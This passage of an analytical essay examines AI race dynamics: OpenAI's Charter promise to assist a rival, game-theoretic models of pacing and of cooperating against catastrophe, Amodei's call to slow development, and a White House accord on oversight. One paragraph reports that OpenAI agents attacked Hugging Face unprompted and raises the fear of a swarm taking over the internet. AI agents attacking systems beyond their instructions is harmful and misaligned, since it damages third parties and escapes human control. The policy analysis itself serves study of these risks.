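| Stops and cuts the safer project's coefficient to 0.20 | 10% |

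Assistance that speeds up development is worse than none, because it shortens the race again. OpenAI's Charter does not specify what kind of assistance the company would give.

The trigger is also ambiguous. It could refer to a project's chance of finishing within two years or, since the clause covers a project that is about to succeed before OpenAI, to its chance of finishing first in that time. A project with a finishing rate of about 0.35 a year has a 50% chance of finishing within two years if nobody else finishes first. If OpenAI has the same rate, the project has only a 38% chance of finishing first within two years. Neither of two evenly matched developers can have a better-than-even chance of beating the other, so on the second reading the clause would not apply to a close race, which is the situation it was meant to prevent.

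OpenAI would also have to accept that the other project is safety-conscious, and developers tend to think themselves safer than their rivals. The rival has a reason to exaggerate both its safety and its progress, since OpenAI would then stop competing with it and start helping it.

The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring, at least formally. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, while its non-profit foundation kept some control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, calls this an important concession and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office who described it as one of the key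 ones.

Not For Private Gain adds that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it was not. The attorneys general can still take legal action if OpenAI disregards its agreement with them. But to enforce this clause, they would probably have to show that a rival project was both safe enough and close enough to AGI, and the Charter leaves OpenAI a lot of room to dispute either.

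The foundation can intervene sooner, because its safety committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But halting a release is much less than giving up the race, and the people who would have to decide have divided duties. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026.

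The foundation also has a financial reason to keep racing. It owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this could bias its safety decisions towards speed. Stopping to help a competitor would probably prevent the foundation from receiving the extra shares.

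OpenAI's more recent statements give the promise less prominence. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five principles and does not repeat the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a weaker and more general commitment. In June, OpenAI (2026) said those five principles guide its work. The Charter was still on its website in August.

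The first of the new principles is to resist concentrating power in a few hands, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent this. Joining forces with the project closest to AGI would remove one of that project's strongest competitors, so OpenAI could cite the principle as a reason not to keep the promise.

Fortune (2026) reports that the mission statement in OpenAI's latest tax filing omits the word "safely", which had appeared in every earlier filing. This is limited evidence that OpenAI's commitment has weakened, because the new wording, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, which contains the promise to stop competing.

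The fate of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is more worrying. For years, a clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison reports that this clause appeared to end in April 2026. This is only one case, and a commercial contract differs from a public promise, but it shows that parties can renegotiate a promise triggered by AGI while AGI is still some way off, especially once a lot of money depends on it.

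### What each form of entry adds

A founder worried about safety doesn't have to train frontier models. The Charter argues that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that the company's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. That is a reason to have access to frontier models, but not necessarily to build them. Outside researchers could get some of that access from an existing developer, although the developer would decide how much.

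In the illustrative model, a frontier entrant adds a competitor and may speed up safety research. A developer that stays behind the frontier adds little speed of its own and studies weaker systems. A group that only does safety research adds nothing to the finishing rate. The assumed value of σ in the table rises from 0.10 to 0.12 with the frontier entrant, 0.115 with the developer behind the frontier, and 0.11 with the safety-only group. The frontier entrant has a finishing rate of 0.10 and the developer behind it has a rate of 0.01, and both have a coefficient of 0.30.

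| Form of entry | Total risk if incumbents don't react | Assumed speed-up by incumbents | Total risk after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 40.0% | – | 40.0% |
| Frontier models | 35.7% | 25% | 38.3% |
| Behind the frontier | 37.8% | 5% | 38.5% |
| Safety research only | 38.7% | 0% | 38.7% |

Frontier entry looks clearly best if rivals do not react. If they react as assumed, the three forms are less than half a percentage point apart, so the ranking depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. The case for building frontier models is therefore strongest for a founder with good reason to think rivals are already going as fast as they can.

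The forms differ more in what happens if the founder is wrong. Suppose the entrant's true coefficient is 0.50 instead of 0.30. After the assumed speed-up, frontier entry raises total risk from 40% to 42.6%. Staying behind the frontier gives 39.1%, because a developer unlikely to win does little harm through its own system. A research group has no system of its own to misjudge, so total risk stays at 40% if it discovers nothing. It does harm only if its work makes rivals faster, for example by making their models more useful.

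An organization that does research without building AI systems gives up any chance of winning the race, most of the revenue that pays for large experiments, and control over how a frontier system is used. It also depends on frontier developers to adopt its results. A developer behind the frontier keeps some revenue and can test its methods on its own products, but the failures it studies may differ from those of the strongest systems.

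Staying behind can also provoke rivals, because they may expect the developer to catch up later. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours of an unreleased Anthropic chatbot. To avoid this reaction, a developer could let an outside body check and enforce a limit on the computing power it uses for training.

The same problem affects groups that start by doing only research. OpenAI began as a non-profit research institution and later became a leading competitor. Staff, money and a reputation for safety make it easier to start training frontier models. Rivals may therefore treat a well-funded research group as a future entrant unless its founding documents prohibit entry and an outside party can enforce them.

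## Whether another developer helps or hinders a joint slowdown

A careful developer that enters the race might lower total risk by helping the field agree to slow down. Such an agreement could matter more than the entrant's own safety, because it would slow every developer. But each entrant is one more party that has to agree and could later break the agreement.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

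In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to control it. Second, in the same period, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

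He saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. As a rough guide to what a year might achieve, total risk in Gan's calibration falls from 75% to 47% if three racing labs adopt the best common limit that delays them by no more than 12 months.

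Amodei proposes three steps, and Anthropic can take only the first, embedded evaluators, by itself. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and the third is for those countries' governments to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He wants others to join because coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. He adds that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

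The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that because laws take time, companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime. The legislation he proposed in November would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Whether companies could slow down without such a law depends on what each would gain by defecting from the slowdown.

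### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh study this question in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, using a model of two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and a firm that pauses can restart at any time.

The hazard in this model depends on how far the more capable system is above a safety threshold, which rises at a rate *g*, slower than full speed. A system at or below the threshold poses no danger, but one above it can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Until that happens, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

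Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race to some distance above the threshold, but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they race below the threshold, keep pace with it when they reach it, and both pause if they are somewhat above it.

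The leader loses its lead by pausing, but the pause can still be worthwhile because the follower has its own reason to slow down once it catches up.

If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that considers only its own speed, and takes its rival's as given, sees a larger gain of (1 − g)α. These two numbers divide the possible hazards into three regions:

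- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between the two numbers, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every point is not.

The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same to a firm.

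To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose α is 0.30, β is 0.20, *g* is 0.5, the discount rate is 15% a year and the hazard is constant above the threshold. The dividing lines are then 5% and 15% a year. The table gives the value of each outcome in years of a firm's present profit.

| Hazard above the threshold (a year) | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
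| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Both |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Both |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold. It does better by slowing down if it expects its rival to pace after catching up. If it expects its rival to race regardless, slowing down is worth about 1.5% less than racing at once, so it races.

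Pacing also has to start in time. With a 10% hazard in the example above, two firms tied in the race would rather keep racing than pause if safety needed more than about three years and three months to catch up. An agreement that firms would have kept early in the race may therefore be impossible later.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the dividing lines fall to 2% and 6%, and pacing becomes the only equilibrium at a 10% hazard. A developer that publishes safety methods for everyone could therefore make a joint slowdown easier, even if it never took part in the talks. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at full speed.

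Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society. Suppose one firm does, and so gives the hazard twice its usual weight. At a true hazard of 3%, this doesn't help, because its ordinary rival still prefers racing. At 10%, the careful firm acts as if the hazard were 20% and would slow down at the threshold when it was ahead, so racing at every point is no longer an equilibrium. The less worried firm therefore determines whether lasting restraint is possible, but a more worried one can help both escape a race that neither wants. The paper solves the game only for identical firms, so these conclusions about unlike firms are inferred from its dividing lines.

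### Why danger restrains these firms

In Tan's deployment game, the prospect of a worse catastrophe never restrains two developers if each thinks the other is as safe as itself, because neither can prevent a catastrophe by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh get a different result because in their model a pause can change how dangerous the world is. A leader that pauses keeps the frontier where it is until its rival catches up, and the rival may then stop too.

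Tan's result holds again if the rival is already level and will never stop. The rival then pushes the frontier forward alone, and the firm that paused faces the same hazard with a smaller business. The two models therefore differ mainly in what they assume the rival would do next. Tan's assumption suits the last weeks of a race, and Fudenberg and Koh's suits the years before, when firms can see each other slow down and still have time to respond.

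### Secret progress

In another version of the model, a firm's progress stays secret for a fixed time, until it deploys the system. A firm can therefore break the agreement and race without its rival noticing or responding. The firm keeps the lead it has built even if its rival starts racing after finding out. With *g* at 0.5, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work.

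In the numerical example, pacing is sustainable with a delay of up to six months at a hazard of 5.5% a year, one year at 6%, and nearly six years at 10%. Above 15%, pacing is sustainable with any delay, and below 5%, it is impossible even with a very short delay. A delay of many months is realistic, since Anthropic held back its first Claude model for most of a year.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might reduce the immediate danger, but in this model rivals would also take longer to learn of each other's progress, which makes a research slowdown harder to sustain.

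Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten or remove the delay, but the evaluators would have to tell rivals how capable a company's unreleased models are, not only that it follows its safety procedures. An entrant that allows such checks removes one source of suspicion, but an agreement still needs every other developer to allow them too.

### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

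In the original two-developer table, going fast was each developer's best choice whatever the other did. Many people describe the real AI race this way, as a prisoner's dilemma that no promise can solve.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, show that the description depends on the size of the danger. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

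(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. When *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, it is 24 points. The table shows one country's payoffs at two levels of *c*.

| This country's pace and its rival's | *c* = 15 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates alone | 69 | 44 |
| Baseline while the rival accelerates | 21 | −4 |
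| Both accelerate | 45 | 20 |

When the cost is 15, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. When it is 40, a country does best by matching its rival, which makes this a coordination game. Both holding back is then an equilibrium, but so is both accelerating, because once the rival has accelerated, a country bears the cost even if it stays slow, much as in Tan's game.

A forum post from August 2026 makes the same objection to the usual description by including an outcome in which nobody builds the technology. If the rival pauses, building is worthwhile only when the probability of disaster is below W/(W + D), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from a disaster. This limit is 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, neither side wants to break a mutual pause, so a treaty would need verification but,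 strictly speaking, no enforcement.

These limits depend on whose values count. A company leader who hopes that AI will greatly extend their own life may not think that a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. In both models, the two sides also have the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that one country in the RAND example puts the cost at 40 and the other puts it at 15. The second accelerates whatever the first does, so the first does better by accelerating too. A careful developer could change the game by producing evidence that raises its rival's estimate above 24.

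Even when both countries put the cost at 40, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It also argues that certainty that an opponent will race might justify racing, but that such certainty is implausible. A developer that enters at full speed while calling for restraint may therefore weaken the trust that restraint depends on.

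Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose both stay at the baseline pace until one accelerates, and both then accelerate for good. If the countries earn the same income at either pace before AGI, a cost of 15 can now sustain restraint, provided the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below 62.5%. The country that accelerates first gains only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. A higher chance of arrival in each round makes this more likely, so restraint is harder to sustain. Restraint is also harder to sustain if the faster country earns more before AGI, as a company with the best model probably would.

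### What a third developer does to an agreement

A standard repeated game, which economists use to study price-fixing cartels, shows why numbers matter. Suppose *n* equal developers gain something from mutual restraint in every period and share it equally. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole gain for one period, after which restraint collapses and nobody gains anything. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next period relative to this one. If the gain is 1 per period, keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 1. Restraint therefore lasts only if

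δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

A period here is the time the other developers need to notice and respond. The last column uses a discount rate of 50% a year, which partly reflects the chance that the race will end before later payoffs arrive.

| Developers | Smallest weight on the next period | Longest delay before the others respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 17 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 10 months |
| 4 | 0.75 | 7 months |
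| 5 | 0.80 | 5 months |

A third developer makes restraint harder because each developer's share shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same. It also makes it harder to trust that everyone will hold back. If each rival independently holds back with probability 80%, a developer can be 80% sure that everyone will when it has one rival, 64% sure with two, and 51% sure with three. If it needed to be 60% sure, as in the RAND example, three rivals would be too many.

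If the third developer is careful and prefers restraint anyway, the other two don't have to worry that it will cheat. But each of them gets a third of the gain instead of half, so they still need a weight of 0.67. If the newcomer took only 10% of the gain, they would need a weight of 0.55. A careful entrant therefore disturbs an agreement least if it stays small, which is hard to do while leading the field.

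The careful developer may do more good by replacing an ordinary one, since that leaves only one developer that might cheat. But if the careful developer would never speed up, its rival can cheat without losing anything later, and the agreement fails no matter how patient the rival is. To hold the rival to the agreement, the careful developer has to be willing to race if the rival does, and the rival has to believe it, which a reputation for caution could make harder.

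The cartel game leaves out the shared danger, and that danger could make developers more willing to keep an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh include it but study only two firms. Gan models three or more labs and concludes that a voluntary promise to adopt the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But each lab in his model sets its research share only once, for the whole takeoff period, so none can punish another for cheating. Neither model shows whether two firms that could sustain pacing would still do so after a third arrived.

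In the illustrative race, if an agreement halved every developer's finishing rate, it would lower total risk from 40% to 30% without the careful entrant. With the entrant, whose coefficient is 0.30, the agreement would lower total risk from 37.5% to 30% if the incumbents did not react to entry. The entrant makes no difference to total risk once there is an agreement, so whether entry was worthwhile can depend on how it affects the chance of reaching one.

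| Chance of agreement without the entrant | Total risk without the entrant | Chance of agreement needed for entry to lower total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.5% | Above 0% |
| 50% | 35.0% | Above 33% |
| 75% | 32.5% | Above 67% |

If the incumbents would have a 50% chance of agreeing to slow down without the entrant, and the entrant reduces that to 20%, total risk rises from 35% to 36%. If the entrant instead raises the chance to 80%, total risk falls to 31.5%. Nobody can measure these chances well, but a founder who expects to help bring about an agreement should at least ask whether the incumbents would reach one more easily without a newcomer.

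### Being heard

Supporters of entry reply that only a frontier developer can get rivals to negotiate. The response to Amodei's call is some evidence for this. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support soon after he published it, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The timing may explain much of this response. Alberto points out that safety concerns had just reached the mainstream after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, and that AI agents had carried out many hacks in the preceding months. According to Outlook India, Altman said that pacing had already been a major topic inside OpenAI. The company might have reached a similar position without a competitor's letter.

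Amodei's second and third steps depend on governments, which were less receptive. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

A leading company that proposes a slowdown also has a credibility problem, because it has more to gain from the proposal than an outsider such as an academic or a small research group would. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of incumbent firms. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

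People can also be heard without founding a company. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. They had influence because they worked at the frontier, which they could have done at companies that already existed.

Even if a developer needs to be at the frontier, it may not need to lead. Amodei accepts that the Race to the Top works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues from this concession that Anthropic could improve other developers' behaviour from second or joint first place, and that its racing leads others to race too.

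The better argument for being at the frontier is that a leader has a concession to offer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the firm in front can lower the hazard by pausing. But this supports entry only if another firm would otherwise have been in front. If the careful developer pushed the frontier forward itself, pausing only stops it from adding more danger.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company is to set up four layers of oversight:

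- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, though it suggests that turning its steps into law over time may make sense. Gan concludes that in his model the accord would not slow the race. Each lab gains as much from speeding up as before, so all three still spend half their compute on capability research.

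The accord could still lower risk by getting companies to do more safety work, but faster racing would cancel part of the benefit. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% of compute to 25%, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the larger safety share allows. Total risk falls from 75% to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, total risk would be 4%.

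The result is similar if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would lower total risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace, but because they speed up, risk falls only to 66%.

Gan also finds that if arriving early no longer improved a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, labs would cut the share of compute they spend on research from 50% to 0.33% without any rule, and total risk would be 12%. If each lab instead bore all the danger created by its own research but still competed for the prize, its research share would be 3.1% and total risk 33%. In this calibration, labs race as hard as they do only because they compete for the prize and also bear only part of the danger they create. An agreement that removed either pressure would therefore achieve most of what a speed limit would. The prize matters less when the danger is smaller. If the full-speed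 risk is 25%, labs with no prize to race for would still spend 5.2% of their compute on research.

The accord does neither of these things, but it might make a later agreement on speed easier to reach. The companies have promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, although Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. They have also accepted outside auditors. If those auditors told the other signatories how much compute each company uses for capability research, a company could not speed up in secret for long. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so for now a rival may learn nothing from them.
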